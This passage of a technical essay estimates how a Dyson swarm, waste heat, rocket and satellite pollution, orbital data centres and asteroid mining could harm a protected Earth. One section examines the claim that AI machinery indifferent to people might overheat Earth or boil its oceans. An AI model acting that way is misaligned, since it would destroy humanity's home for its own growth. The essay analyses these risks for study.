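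He therefore suggested building only part of a sphere, at 2.13 AU. It would cover 22% of the sky as seen from the Sun and supply 1.56 × 10²⁵ W, or 4% of the Sun's output, while warming Earth by less than 3 K. The silicon would weigh 1.3 × 10²³ kg, nearly twice as much as the Moon. Spread over that area, it would form a layer 0.2 mm thick, about as thick as an ordinary solar cell, with nothing left over for frames or wiring.

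Universe Today reports that a complete sphere outside Earth's orbit would warm Earth by 140 K. It gives no radius, though the warming depends strongly on it. Energy balance gives about that much warming for a black sphere between 1.0 and 1.2 AU, depending on how one treats the greenhouse effect. At 2.13 AU, a complete sphere would warm Earth by 44 to 65 K. The 140 K figure is therefore not the warming to expect from completing Peters's partial sphere, though even 44 K would be enough to end the reserve.

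Peters calculates that the partial sphere would warm Earth by 3 K, less than the simple estimate. If panels covering 22% of a sphere at 2.13 AU were black on both faces, they would send about 37 W/m² to Earth and warm it by 7 to 9 K before feedbacks. A warming of 3 K corresponds to 11 to 16 W/m². The coatings probably explain the difference, because an inner face that emits a fifth to a third as much heat as a black surface would give Peters's figure. If his energy balance holds clouds, ice and water vapour fixed, as textbook balances usually do, feedbacks would raise the 3 K to about 7 K. pv magazine and Universe Today both compare his figure with the warming that people are already causing, and in that case the comparison would understate the sphere's effect.

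A coating on the inner face would not protect Earth if the sphere were complete. A surface that emits infrared poorly also absorbs it poorly, so the radiation would reflect around inside until it was as intense as it would be between black walls. Openings let radiation escape before it builds up to that level, which is why Peters's design can be tolerable at 22% coverage but lethal at 100%.

### Where collectors work best

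Wright's 2023 paper examines where a given amount of material would be most useful to its owners. If they have little material, the best place is as close to the Sun as the machinery can survive, because the gain from stronger light outweighs the loss of efficiency. The mathematical optimum is around 1.6 solar radii, but a panel there would be nearly as hot as the Sun's surface, so in practice the distance is limited by the temperature the engines can withstand. A young swarm would therefore probably be hot and well inside Earth's orbit.

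As the collectors multiply, they start to shade one another, and their best distance from the Sun grows. For a swarm on random orbits with the same total area as a sphere with a radius of 1 AU, Wright's results put the best distance at about 0.4 AU for ordinary work and 0.7 AU for computing. The swarm would let through only 0.2% of the sunlight at 0.4 AU and 13% at 0.7 AU. By coincidence, 13% is about what Earth would need to balance the infrared. Even with no gap in the computing swarm, the one-layer model gives Earth an average surface temperature between 7 and 16 °C, though its daylight would be permanently dim.

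Digital minds might prefer colder collectors, because the minimum energy for erasing a bit of information is proportional to temperature, so a cold computer can do more with each joule. Wright's 2020 review suggested that larger spheres might bring great benefits for this reason, but the 2023 paper stresses that the gains are small for the material used. Doubling the material adds only about 20% to the computing. Moving a complete sphere from 1 AU to 172 AU, where it would run at 30 K, would multiply the computing by 14 and the area by about 30,000. Such a sphere would be nearly harmless to Earth, adding 0.05 W/m², but neighbours short of material would be least likely to build it.

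*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (2014) similarly predicts waste heat at temperatures not far from 300 K. This is because cooling the waste heat from 290 K to 29 K would raise the ideal efficiency only from 95% to 99.5%, but radiating the same power would take 10,000 times the area. A complete sphere around the Sun at 300 K would have a radius of 1.7 AU, a little beyond Mars's orbit, and Earth's surface inside it would average 77 °C.

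Several nested spheres could be worse for Earth than a single one. In this arrangement, which science fiction and some technical writing call a Matrioshka brain, each sphere runs on heat from the one inside it. Wright finds that nesting has no advantage for computers at the theoretical limit of efficiency, but has some for living habitats and less efficient computers, because the same energy can do useful work several times on its way out. His example has five spheres, at 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 K. In our solar system, Earth would lie between the first, at 0.16 AU, and the second, at 1.7 AU. It would get no sunlight, but heat from both spheres would keep it at 72 °C or more.

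These results suggest that the designs that use material best are generally not the ones that are safe for a reserve, so neighbours would have to choose safety deliberately. The results do not predict what neighbours would build. Wright warns that real technology will face constraints nobody can guess, and his optimum leaves out any value neighbours might place on Earth.

### Keeping the heat away from Earth

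The simplest way to protect Earth from the heat of a complete outer sphere is to build the sphere farther from the Sun. A black sphere would need a radius of about 16 AU to limit Earth's warming to 1 K before feedbacks. With feedbacks included, the radius rises to about 25 AU, between the orbits of Uranus and Neptune, and the sphere would need more than 600 times the area of one at 1 AU.

The collectors that would catch the stray sunlight passing through the gap would also heat Earth less if they were farther away. If they were only a million kilometres beyond Earth, they would fill much of the night sky and send back tens of watts per square metre. At 0.3 AU beyond Earth, the heat would drop to about 0.1 W/m².

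Neighbours could also collect energy in one place and use it in another. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. I* (2014) notes that a swarm's collecting, working and radiating surfaces need not coincide, and describes collectors close to the star that feed factories elsewhere. Factories beyond Neptune could release their heat without harming Earth, but the collectors would also give off heat. An ideal collector at 10 solar radii must shed about 21% of the energy it absorbs, and cells with Peters's 25% efficiency would shed 75%. For a complete swarm, either amount is hundreds of times more than a reserve with a full-daylight gap could tolerate.

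The collectors would therefore have to direct their heat away from Earth. Outside Earth's orbit, this would reduce the work they produce by less than 1%, provided that the swarm is far from complete. A panel at 2.13 AU runs at about 227 K if it radiates from both faces and 270 K if it radiates only outward. By the standard formula for an ideal engine, this difference lowers its efficiency from 96.1% to 95.3%. In principle, Earth would then receive almost no heat from these collectors.

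A complete outer sphere needs a more sophisticated solution because infrared builds up inside it. Wright discusses optical circulators, which send light along a one-way route. Light entering the first port leaves at the second, but light entering the second leaves at a third. A sphere lined with these devices could absorb radiation from inside and release all its heat outside. Wright uses them to show what physics permits, and offers no design for covering a sphere wider than Earth's orbit.

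One-sided panels that radiate outward do not help when the swarm is inside Earth's orbit, because Earth is also outward from the swarm. The collectors would need separate radiators, set parallel to the plane of Earth's orbit so that they radiated mostly north and south. A flat radiator lying exactly in that plane would be edge-on to Earth and send almost no heat toward it, but radiators above or below the plane would still expose part of one face. In a sparse, evenly spread swarm, about 40% of the original heat would still reach Earth if the swarm were at Mercury's distance, and about 5% if it were at 10 solar radii. Mirrored shades on the side facing Earth could remove most of the rest. The neighbours would lose little energy this way, since Earth takes up a tiny part of the sky, but they would have to keep every radiator pointed correctly. Unless the swarm left a gap for sunlight, they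 would also have to let enough heat through to keep Earth from freezing.

Peters's paper says that a sphere would make planetary temperature control systems necessary, and likens the task to dealing with global warming. Offsetting 3 K of warming would require blocking about 4% of sunlight, if feedbacks amplify the heating and the shading equally. Offsetting the heat from a complete sphere at 2.13 AU would require blocking about three-quarters of sunlight. Shading can therefore correct a modest leak of heat, but it would be better to prevent a large one.

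### Light sent back to the Sun

Some of a swarm's heat and reflected light returns to the Sun. This could alter the Sun itself, because a star responds to added energy by expanding and cooling, which slows the nuclear reactions in its core. In *Evolutionary and Observational Consequences of Dyson Sphere Feedback*, Huston and Wright (2021) tested this with a computer model of stars from 0.2 to 2 times the Sun's mass. They simulated returning between 1% and 50% of each star's light to its surface and followed the star to the end of its hydrogen-burning life.

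Small stars changed a great deal, because moving gas carries the returned energy deep inside. In a star of the Sun's mass, the churning outer layer holds only 2% of the material, and little of the energy gets past it. Changing the core's output by 1% required returning 45% of the star's light. Returning 50% lengthened the star's life from 8.88 to 8.94 billion years. Centauri Dreams' *Dyson Sphere Feedback* (2022) suggests that engineers might use the effect to extend a star's life, but the gain for the Sun would hardly be worthwhile.

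Ordinary swarms fall far below these levels. *Project Hephaistos I* (2022), a search for partial Dyson spheres, calculates that a sphere at 1,000 K covering 90% of a Sun-like star would return 0.04% of the star's light. Huston and Wright's formula gives about 0.5% for a complete black sphere at 10 solar radii.

Returned light affects the Sun's surface more than its core, and the surface is the part visible from Earth through the gap. The surface heats up until it radiates the extra energy away. If 1% of the Sun's light comes back, its face becomes about 1% brighter and Earth warms by roughly 1.8 °C. The 0.5% returned by black collectors at 10 solar radii would cause about half that warming. Mirrors are a greater risk, because a swarm covering 5% of the sphere and facing the Sun squarely would return 5% of its light. Tilting the mirrors so that their reflections miss both the Sun and Earth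 would avoid the problem, but it would somewhat reduce the lift that sunlight gives to mirrors hovering over the Sun's poles.

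## Heat and pollution from industry on Earth and in low orbit

The neighbours will have factories and launch sites on Earth, and perhaps computers in low orbit, before they have a swarm of collectors. Earth receives only a tiny fraction of the infrared from a distant collector, but all the heat from a factory on the ground. An industry far too small to affect Earth's temperature from a distant orbit could therefore overheat the planet if it operated on the ground.

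### How waste heat enters the energy balance

Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, start from the one-layer model of the atmosphere and add a term Q, the heat that industry releases per square metre of the planet's surface:

(1 − A) × S/4 + Q = (1 − ε/2) × σTₛ⁴

Dividing this by the same equation without Q cancels the atmosphere and leaves the warming ΔT as a fraction of the original temperature T₀:

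ΔT/T₀ = (1 + 4Q / ((1 − A)S))^¼ − 1

If industry releases a small amount of heat, Q, per square metre, Earth's temperature rises by a fraction equal to a quarter of Q divided by the 238 W/m² of sunlight that Earth absorbs. This formula underestimates the warming because it leaves out feedbacks. Balbi and Lingam compared it with a climate simulation of heavily industrialised regions that release 1.2 W/m². The formula gives 0.36 K of warming, and the simulation gave 0.44 to 0.54 K.

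They treat all the energy that people use as waste heat, because power plants lose more than half of their input and the machines they supply lose some of the rest. The assumption is sounder than that reason suggests, since nearly all the useful work also ends up as heat. More efficient machines can do the same job with less energy, but the energy they use still warms the planet unless somebody sends it back into space.

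The source of the energy makes a large difference. Fusion, fission and fossil fuels release energy that would otherwise have stayed locked up, so all of it counts towards Q. Power beamed down from space counts in full as well, because that sunlight would have missed Earth. Solar panels on the ground use light that was arriving anyway, and they warm the planet only by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected. For panels with albedo Aₚ that collect power P, Balbi and Lingam give the extra heat as

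Qₚ = P × (A − Aₚ) / (1 − Aₚ)

Given Earth's albedo of 0.3, perfectly black solar panels add 0.3 watts of heat for each watt of sunlight they absorb (P). Ordinary panels turn only about a fifth of that light into electricity, so they add 1.5 watts of heat per watt of electricity. A nuclear plant releases about three, and a receiver for beamed microwaves perhaps 1.2.

The formula probably overstates the heat that solar panels add. Most of Earth's albedo comes from clouds, which panels on the ground leave in place. The ground and sea reflect only about 12% of the light that reaches them, and at that value a panel with an albedo of 0.05 adds about 0.4 watts of heat per watt of electricity. Panels add more heat in bright desert and almost none on dark ocean. But if black panels caught all the light that reaches Earth, the surface would average 42 °C and no light would be left for plants.

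### How long steady growth could continue

Balbi and Lingam use two thresholds. At 6 K of rapid warming, an ecological model they cite predicts a global collapse of biodiversity. At about 42 K, water vapour rises high enough for the planet to lose its oceans to space. Counting from 1800, when the world used about 0.7 terawatts (TW, or trillion watts), they conclude that growth in energy use of around 1% a year crosses thresholds like these within about 1,000 years. At 1% growth, warming takes some 970 years to reach 6 K and 1,180 years to reach 42 K.

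A second calculation in the paper seems to contain a unit error. It estimates how long industry could grow on a planet that starts at the cold edge of its star's habitable zone, and again gives less than 1,000 years. The corresponding power limit is 300 to 1,000 TW, which would warm Earth by less than 1 K according to the paper's own formula. This result would follow from entering the zone's width in multiples of Earth's insolation instead of watts per square metre. With the correct units, the Sun's zone allows about 1,350 years at 1% growth. The error does not affect the two temperature thresholds.

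Energy use has actually grown by about 2% a year since 1800, so the time left is shorter. In 2022 the world used 180,000 terawatt-hours, an average of 20.5 TW. Spread over Earth's 5.1 × 10¹⁴ m², this is 0.04 W/m², compared with 2.7 W/m² from the greenhouse gases that people have added. Warming the surface by 1 K takes 3.3 W/m² by the formula, or about 1.3 W/m² with feedbacks at the central estimate of climate sensitivity. The number of years of growth at rate a that separate present power P₀ from a larger power P is

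t = ln(P/P₀) / ln(1 + a)

which gives the following:

| Warming | Power used on Earth | Multiple of 2022 use | Years at 1% growth | Years at 3% | Years at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 K, with feedbacks | 660 TW | 32 | 350 | 118 | 36 |
| 1 K, formula alone | 1,700 TW | 83 | 444 | 149 | 46 |
| 6 K, formula alone | 10,400 TW | 510 | 626 | 211 | 65 |
| 42 K, formula alone | 88,000 TW | 4,300 | 840 | 283 | 88 |

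All of these figures assume energy from a source outside Earth's present energy balance, such as fusion. They are equilibrium values. The oceans would delay part of the warming by decades or more, which matters most for the figures in the last column.

The growth rate matters far more than the details of the climate. A tenfold cut in waste heat would delay a given amount of warming by 231 years at 1% growth but only 24 years at 10%. Growth of 10% is more than most people would plan for in a human economy, but it is slow for machines that build more machines. The industry in Armstrong and Sandberg's Mercury plan doubles about every seven months in its last years. If world power use grew that fast from its present level, it would be enough to warm Earth by 1 K in about three years.

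### A ceiling on power used on Earth

A reserve therefore needs a limit on the total power used on its surface. The limit has to cover everyone, because a watt from a neighbour's data centre warms the planet as much as a watt from a kitchen. A rule that only kept neighbours from harming the residents' land or taking their sunlight would not limit this heat.

Limiting the warming from waste heat to 0.3 °C would cap energy use at about 200 TW, ten times the present level. Ten billion biological humans, each using as much energy as the average American, about 9 kW, would need 90 TW, less than half the cap. But industrial growth that raised total energy use by 3% a year would reach the cap in 78 years, and at 10% a year it would take 24.

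Fusion, fission and beamed power would have to count in full toward the ceiling, and ground-based solar according to how much it darkens the surface. Balbi and Lingam suggest that wind, hydroelectric and tidal power may add no direct heat at all, though they doubt that these sources could power sustained exponential growth. Fossil fuels need a much stricter limit of their own, because the carbon dioxide they emit traps far more heat than burning them releases.

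*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, a 2026 preprint, applies this reasoning to digital minds and treats waste heat as "strictly proportional to the scale and speed of the computation". That holds only while the hardware stays the same. Chips have become far more efficient over the decades and still use well above the theoretical minimum energy per operation, so computing on Earth could keep growing for some time under a ceiling on power. The growth would eventually stop, since a thousandfold gain in efficiency allows only about ten doublings of computation.

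Balbi and Lingam describe three ways in which exponential growth on a planet can end: the species dies out, it stops growing, or it moves its industry into space. The residents of a reserve would want their neighbours to move industry into space, so the two sides' interests largely align. Balbi and Lingam also briefly mention blocking some sunlight to make room for more waste heat. Blocking 1% of it would offset about 1,200 TW, sixty times present energy use. The residents would then live with dimmer light and face rapid warming if the shade failed while the factories kept running.

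### Would machines boil the oceans?

Some writers on AI risk expect machines that do not care about people to ignore any such ceiling. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares make the claim most directly in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, they write that an AI would begin on Earth and could boil away the oceans "as coolant for computation". According to a review in The Spectator, the book's own scenario has small fusion generators that copy themselves every hour until the oceans boil. MIRI's *The Problem* similarly predicts that heat and waste products from fast-growing machinery could make Earth uninhabitable within a few months. None of these sources gives a figure for the power required, but it can be estimated.

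The oceans hold about 1.4 × 10²¹ kg of water. Heating a kilogram of seawater to 100 °C and turning it into steam takes about 2.6 million joules, so evaporating the oceans would take 3.7 × 10²⁷ J. That is about 670 years of the sunlight reaching Earth, or ten seconds of the Sun's total output. Fusing less than a thousandth of the deuterium (heavy hydrogen) in seawater would release that much energy.

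The ocean, however, can absorb only a limited amount of industrial heat. Steam carries heat away from a machine but releases it elsewhere on Earth when it condenses. Once the water is hot, Earth can lose heat only by radiating it to space. In the one-layer model, holding the surface at 100 °C requires 430 W/m² of heat in addition to sunlight. Over the whole Earth, that is 2.2 × 10¹⁷ W, about 11,000 times present power use and more than all the sunlight that Earth intercepts.

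Water vapour limits how much heat a planet with oceans can radiate, and many climate models put the limit only 40 to 60 W/m² above what Earth radiates now. Industry that stayed above that level, at 1,000 to 1,500 times present power use, would cause a runaway greenhouse, in which the oceans keep evaporating until they are gone. Even at 2.2 × 10¹⁷ W, the oceans would take about 600 years to evaporate completely. Evaporating them in one year would take 1.2 × 10²⁰ W, nearly six million times present use.

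MIRI's claim about months is easier to satisfy, because people would die long before the oceans were gone. Warming the air and the top 50 metres of the sea by 10 K in six months would take roughly 130 W/m², or 3,000 times present energy use, which is only about 12 doublings from today's 20 TW. Industry could reach that level in four months if it doubled every ten days, in a year if it doubled every month, and in 85 years if it grew by 10% a year. The physics permits the claim, but the date depends entirely on a doubling time nobody has measured. Hourly copying is an assumption of the story. A fusion generator is much harder to copy than an alga, though fast replication is not absurd, since algae can double in a day.

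It is less clear that machines would gain much by staying on Earth. At 500 K and with no greenhouse effect, Earth would radiate 1.8 × 10¹⁸ W, which is five billionths of the Sun's output. Machines that wanted more power would have to leave anyway, so using up Earth gives them at most a head start. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a head start is valuable because distant galaxies are moving out of reach. The time saved depends on how much faster factories could multiply on Earth than on an asteroid or the Moon. If the difference is small, machines would gain very little by boiling the oceans, though they might still do it if they placed no value on Earth.

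Waste heat would begin to do serious harm at a few dozen times present power use, far below anything that would boil water, so boiling is too high a threshold for protecting the reserve. According to the news report *Forget woke chatbots*, Yudkowsky pointed to Earth's ability to radiate heat as a physical limit and said that with unchecked growth "the humans get cooked in a very literal sense". Going from a 200 TW ceiling to the power needed to warm the planet by 10 K in six months would take about 60 years if power use grew 10% a year, or about eight months if it doubled every month.

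### Soot, metal and ozone

Rockets release too little heat to matter. SpaceX's Starship burns roughly a thousand tonnes of methane per flight, and one launch every second would add only 0.1 W/m². Their exhaust matters at much lower launch rates, because rockets are the only large machines that put soot directly into the stratosphere, the dry layer that contains most of Earth's ozone. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot in the stratosphere can last for years. Ryan and colleagues (2022) estimated that a kilogram of rocket soot warms the atmosphere about 500 times as much as an average kilogram of soot from ground sources and aircraft.

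Maloney and colleagues (2022) modelled a tenfold increase in soot from rockets, which then emitted about 1,000 tonnes a year. In the model, parts of the stratosphere warmed by 0.5 to 2 °C, winds shifted, and the ozone layer thinned. Revell and colleagues (2025) modelled about 2,000 launches a year by 2030, with a mixture of fuels, and found 0.3% less ozone worldwide and up to 4% less over Antarctica in spring. Much of that loss came from chlorine emitted by solid-fuel boosters. Methane rockets emit no chlorine, and how much soot large methane engines produce is still poorly known, so these results do not apply directly to a fleet of Starships.

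Satellites also pollute the stratosphere when they burn up on re-entry. Murphy and colleagues (2023) flew instruments through the stratosphere and found aluminium and other spacecraft metals in about 10% of the larger sulphuric acid particles there. Ferreira and colleagues (2024) estimated that a 250 kg satellite leaves about 30 kg of aluminium oxide, which can help chlorine to destroy ozone. In a later model by Maloney and colleagues (2025), 10,000 tonnes of the oxide a year changed temperatures in parts of the upper atmosphere by up to 1.5 °C. These effects on ozone and temperature come from models, and nobody has yet observed them in the atmosphere.

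### Data centres in orbit

On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, authorised SpaceX to launch up to a million orbital data centres under the name Starmind. The satellites will be 70 to 75 metres in size and orbit at 500 to 1,002 km, according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026). *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the company must have the first one in orbit by November 2033 and finish by November 2040. SpaceX's application, filed in January 2026, described the constellation as a first step towards a civilisation that can harness the Sun's full power, and so in effect towards a Dyson swarm.

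Suppliers and competitors are preparing too. Wall (2026) reports in *The heart of Starmind* that on 1 December the chipmaker Nvidia announced a computing platform for the Starmind satellites. Jewett (2026) reports in *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin* that Google has booked a Blue Origin rocket to launch satellites for its own programme, Project Suncatcher. These are plans for the 2030s, though, and a licence does not guarantee that a constellation will be built.

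Heffernan (2026), in *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts*, an article on a trading-news site, estimates that the full constellation would use 175 gigawatts for computing. That would be less than 1% of the power the world uses now. If the solar panels are 22% efficient, the satellites would absorb about 800 gigawatts of sunlight and give it all off as heat. About a quarter of that heat, or 200 gigawatts, would reach Earth, because Earth fills so much of the sky at those heights. This would warm the surface by about 0.0003 °C. If every satellite passed in front of the Sun at once, they would reduce the sunlight reaching Earth by five parts in a million.

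More than 300 such constellations would have to operate before their heat warmed Earth by 0.1 °C. The same computers on the ground would release 175 gigawatts, or about 500 including losses from the nuclear plants that powered them. Moving them a few hundred kilometres up would spare Earth at most about 60% of the heat, unless their radiators faced away from the planet. Low orbit therefore offers little escape from the ceiling, and neighbours whose industry outgrew Earth would have to move it much farther away.

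A single constellation could cause a pollution problem. When SpaceX merged with the AI company xAI in February 2026, SpaceX's head, Elon Musk, gave a planning figure of 100 kilowatts of computing per tonne of satellite. At that ratio, Starmind would weigh 1.75 million tonnes. If each satellite lasted five years, the design life of SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites, 350,000 tonnes would fall back every year. By Ferreira's ratio, this would produce about 40,000 tonnes of aluminium oxide a year, four times the amount in Maloney's 2025 model. Replacing the satellites would take about 3,500 Starship flights a year, each carrying 100 tonnes. That is about ten times the number of orbital launches worldwide in 2025.

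These figures are rough, and lighter or longer-lived satellites would lower them, but they suggest that chemical pollution will limit industry in low orbit long before heat does. The Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space, and the American Astronomical Society have raised concerns about the plan. The concerns listed in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) include the effects of re-entry on the atmosphere, interference with astronomy, and the risk of collisions that could set off chain reactions of debris.

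A damaged ozone layer would let in more ultraviolet light, which would harm people, crops and plankton but would not make Earth uninhabitable. The layer would recover over years to decades once the pollution stopped. Neighbours could avoid most of the damage by building satellites from lunar or asteroid material and sending old ones away from Earth instead of burning them up in its atmosphere.

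## Asteroid mining and the dismantling of planets

Building satellites from lunar or asteroid material would keep most of the soot and metal from rockets out of Earth's atmosphere, but it would also mean moving very large masses around the solar system. The risk to Earth depends on which bodies the neighbours mine, and that depends largely on how heavy their collectors are.

### Where the material would come from

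Harry lists the mass of each body and the energy needed to lift a kilogram off it. The last two columns below show the mass per square metre if the neighbours spread the whole body over a sphere around the Sun.

| Body | Mass (kg) | Energy to lift 1 kg (MJ) | Spread at Mercury's distance (kg/m²) | Spread at 1 AU (kg/m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid belt | 2 × 10²¹ | about 0 | 0.05 | 0.007 |
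| Moon | 7 × 10²² | 3 | 1.7 | 0.25 |
| Mercury | 3.3 × 10²³ | 9 | 8 | 1.2 |
| Mars | 6 × 10²³ | 13 | 14 | 2.1 |
| Jupiter's moons | 4 × 10²³ | about 3 | 10 | 1.4 |
| Kuiper belt | 1 × 10²³ | about 0 | 2.4 | 0.4 |

Blain (2024), in *Did WISE detect Dyson Spheres/Structures around Gaia–2MASS-selected stars?*, doubts that a collector could be thinner than a few millimetres, because it has to gather and carry away about a kilowatt per square metre. Even a one-millimetre shell with the density of water would need 3 × 10²³ kg at 1 AU, or 150 times the mass of the asteroid belt. The belt could supply such a shell only out to 0.09 AU. Blain's absolute lower limit is ten micrometres, since an absorber must be at least a few wavelengths thick. At that limit, a fifth of the belt would be enough for a complete shell at Mercury's distance.

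Asteroids could supply enough material to darken Earth, but a swarm of sturdy collectors would use up a planet or several large moons. Mercury has plenty of metal and strong sunlight. Lifting material off Venus takes six times as much energy per kilogram as lifting it off Mercury, and Jupiter's moons receive only a twenty-seventh of the sunlight that Earth does. The Moon might be mined before any of these, because it is close to existing industry on Earth and has 35 times the mass of the asteroid belt. Near-Earth asteroids, whose orbits come close to Earth's, are the most likely first targets, but together they have less than a thousandth of the belt's mass.

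### How a small push can cause an impact

An asteroid hits Earth only if their orbits nearly touch and both bodies reach the same place at the same time. Miners could change the timing with a very gentle push. Pushing an asteroid forward widens its orbit, so it takes longer to go round and arrives late. After a time t, a change in speed Δv has shifted it along its orbit by about

δ ≈ 3 × Δv × t

Changing an asteroid's velocity by 7 millimetres per second shifts its position by 6,400 km, Earth's radius, over ten years. An ion engine could give a one-kilometre asteroid that push with about 300 tonnes of propellant. The push could turn a near miss into an impact, or prevent one.

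A rock in the middle of the asteroid belt would have to slow by about 5 km/s for its orbit to reach Earth's, so a mining accident there would not send it to Earth. Near-Earth asteroids, and any freight the neighbours ship inward from the belt, are more dangerous.

The table below shows the energy of an impact at 20 km/s, which *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* (Sagan and Ostro, 1994) gives as the typical speed. The figures are for rock with a density of 2,600 kg/m³. For comparison, the largest nuclear bomb ever tested released 50 megatons.

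| Diameter | Mass (kg) | Energy (megatons of TNT) | Rough natural interval | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 1.4 × 10⁹ | 65 | 10,000 years | Destroys a city or a small region |
| 1 km | 1.4 × 10¹² | 65,000 | 500,000 years | Devastates a country, may cool the whole planet |
| 10 km | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 65 million | 100 million years | Mass extinction |

Sagan and Ostro put the threshold for a global catastrophe at an impactor diameter of about 1.5 km. An impact of that size would throw enough dust into the stratosphere to stop agriculture for a time and probably kill more than a billion people. A body about 10 km across hit Earth 66 million years ago and wiped out around 75% of species.

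Freight is a hazard because there would be so much of it. Suppose the neighbours build a thin swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun, using 3 × 10²⁰ kg of belt material. If they ship it in loads of a billion kilograms, each about as heavy as a 90-metre asteroid, 300 billion loads will cross Earth's distance from the Sun. If they lose control of one load in a million, 300,000 will drift on orbits that cross Earth's. Sagan and Ostro thought there were about 320,000 natural asteroids of 100 metres or more on such orbits, and current estimates are several times lower. A loss rate that would be excellent in most industries could therefore raise the rate of such impacts to several times the natural rate. Splitting the freight into loads of a few tonnes would remove most of the danger, because loose rock of that size breaks up high in the atmosphere.

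### Asteroids as weapons

Sagan and Ostro's main concern was deliberate misuse. They argued that any technology able to turn an asteroid away from Earth could also turn a harmless one towards it. They accepted that aiming an asteroid at Earth is harder than deflecting one, but not by orders of magnitude. Their example was the asteroid 1991 OA, which nuclear explosions totalling about 60 megatons could steer into Earth in 2070. Astronomers then knew of about 100 Earth-crossing asteroids at least a kilometre across, and only about one of these a century would pass close enough to be usable. If all of the roughly 2,000 were catalogued, a suitable one would be available within a few years.

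The chance of a natural impact that would wreck civilisation was one in a few thousand per century. Sagan and Ostro thought that a tyrant, a fanatic or a careless technician was probably more likely than nature to cause one. They recommended cataloguing asteroids but waiting to build the means to move them until a threatening one was found, since there would probably be decades of warning. This advice is of little use to a reserve, because its neighbours would be moving asteroids for their own purposes.

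Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, argues in *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* that asteroids would make poor weapons. A defender only has to make an asteroid miss Earth, whereas an attacker has to hit a small target and stop the defender from deflecting the asteroid. Asteroids are also slow, easy to spot and indiscriminate, and each can be used only once. Even at 240,000 miles per hour, one would take 24 days to cover the average distance from Mars to Earth. Anyone able to steer a large asteroid could also build cheaper weapons.

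But Founders Pledge accepts that the risk may grow once people or AI systems settle the solar system. It draws on the political scientist Daniel Deudney, who argued in *Dark Skies* (2020) that settlers elsewhere could bombard Earth without suffering the climate effects, and that a Martian colony would have a military advantage because Mars has a shallower gravity well and is closer to the asteroid belt. Founders Pledge replies that such settlers would have better weapons, such as powerful beams of light.

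That answer is convincing about what a hostile civilisation would choose, but it should not reassure a reserve much. The defender has an advantage only if it has telescopes and spacecraft, and a reserve that has given up everything beyond its own vicinity may have neither. United and hostile neighbours would not need asteroids, because they could block the Sun. An asteroid is a more plausible weapon for a small faction that controls a few mining tugs but not the swarm. The reserve's best protection against such a faction is probably the right to track everything that crosses Earth's orbit, and enough spacecraft of its own to deflect an incoming asteroid.

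### What the DART test showed

So far, people have moved only one asteroid system by a measured amount. On 26 September 2022, NASA's 580 kg DART spacecraft hit Dimorphos, a moonlet about 150 metres wide that orbits the larger asteroid Didymos, at 6.1 km/s. The impact shortened the moonlet's 12-hour orbit by 33 minutes, more than models had predicted. Thomas and Chesley (2023) concluded in *Orbital Period Change of Dimorphos Due to the DART Kinetic Impact* that debris flying off the moonlet had added significantly to the spacecraft's push.

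In *Direct detection of an asteroid's heliocentric deflection*, Makadia and colleagues (2026) found that DART's impact on Dimorphos changed the speed at which Dimorphos and Didymos together orbit the Sun by 11.7 micrometres per second. Debris thrown off by the impact roughly doubled the push. At that rate, the pair would take nearly 6,000 years to shift by one Earth radius. A lone asteroid of Dimorphos's mass, given the same push, would take about 27 years. NASA says that DART could not have put Didymos on a collision course with Earth.

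The European spacecraft Hera has reached the pair, and Astronomy Now's *NASA’s spacecraft impact left stadium-sized crater in asteroid, ESA’s Hera reveals* (2026) describes its first results. The crater is almost as wide as Dimorphos, the moonlet is tumbling, and hundreds of boulders are moving around the two asteroids.

These results support Founders Pledge on one point. The push from a collision depends on how much debris flies off, which is hard to predict, so a projectile is much better at making an asteroid miss than at making it hit. A mining tug can stay with the asteroid and keep correcting its course, so neighbours who could use one to deliver an asteroid to a factory could also deliver it to Earth.

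### Whether neighbours would make Earth safer

Asteroids would threaten the reserve even if it had no neighbours. At Sagan and Ostro's rate of roughly one global catastrophe every 500,000 years, Earth would suffer about 2,000 in the next billion years. Astronomers have since found more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids larger than a kilometre, and none of those is on course to hit Earth in the next century. But the asteroid belt keeps supplying new ones, so the long-term danger remains.

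Neighbours could reduce this danger by clearing near-Earth asteroids and mining the asteroid belt, which replenishes them. Comets from the far outer solar system, which Sagan and Ostro thought might make up a quarter of the serious hazard, give only a few months' warning, but neighbours could get much more by stationing detectors far from the Sun. If the neighbours caused a global catastrophe less often than once in 500,000 years and prevented most natural ones, the reserve would be safer with them.

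### Where mining debris goes

Asteroids have such weak gravity that waste thrown off at walking pace can escape. Fladeland, Boley and Byers (2019), in *Meteoroid Stream Formation Due to the Extraction of Space Resources from Asteroids*, simulated the streams of waste that mining would release from four near-Earth asteroids. They released grains between 2 and 760 micrometres wide over ten simulated years, typically at about 1 m/s, and followed each stream for a century in total. Sunlight quickly spread the finest grains around the whole orbit. Coarse grains from Ryugu stayed near the asteroid for 50 years, until a close encounter with Earth scattered them.

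If 6% of the asteroid became such grains, the streams from two of the four would outnumber natural meteoroids at their peak, but only among the largest grains. For Ryugu, that means losing 7,400 tonnes a day for a decade. Fladeland and colleagues found the result partly reassuring, since proper limits on mining would keep the streams well below the natural background. Grains this small burn up in the air, so they threaten satellites and equipment on the Moon rather than people on the ground. But a swarm would need far more mining than this. If the neighbours handled 3 × 10²⁰ kg and lost a billionth of it as grit on Earth-crossing orbits, the resulting stream would be ten times as heavy as the one simulated for Ryugu.

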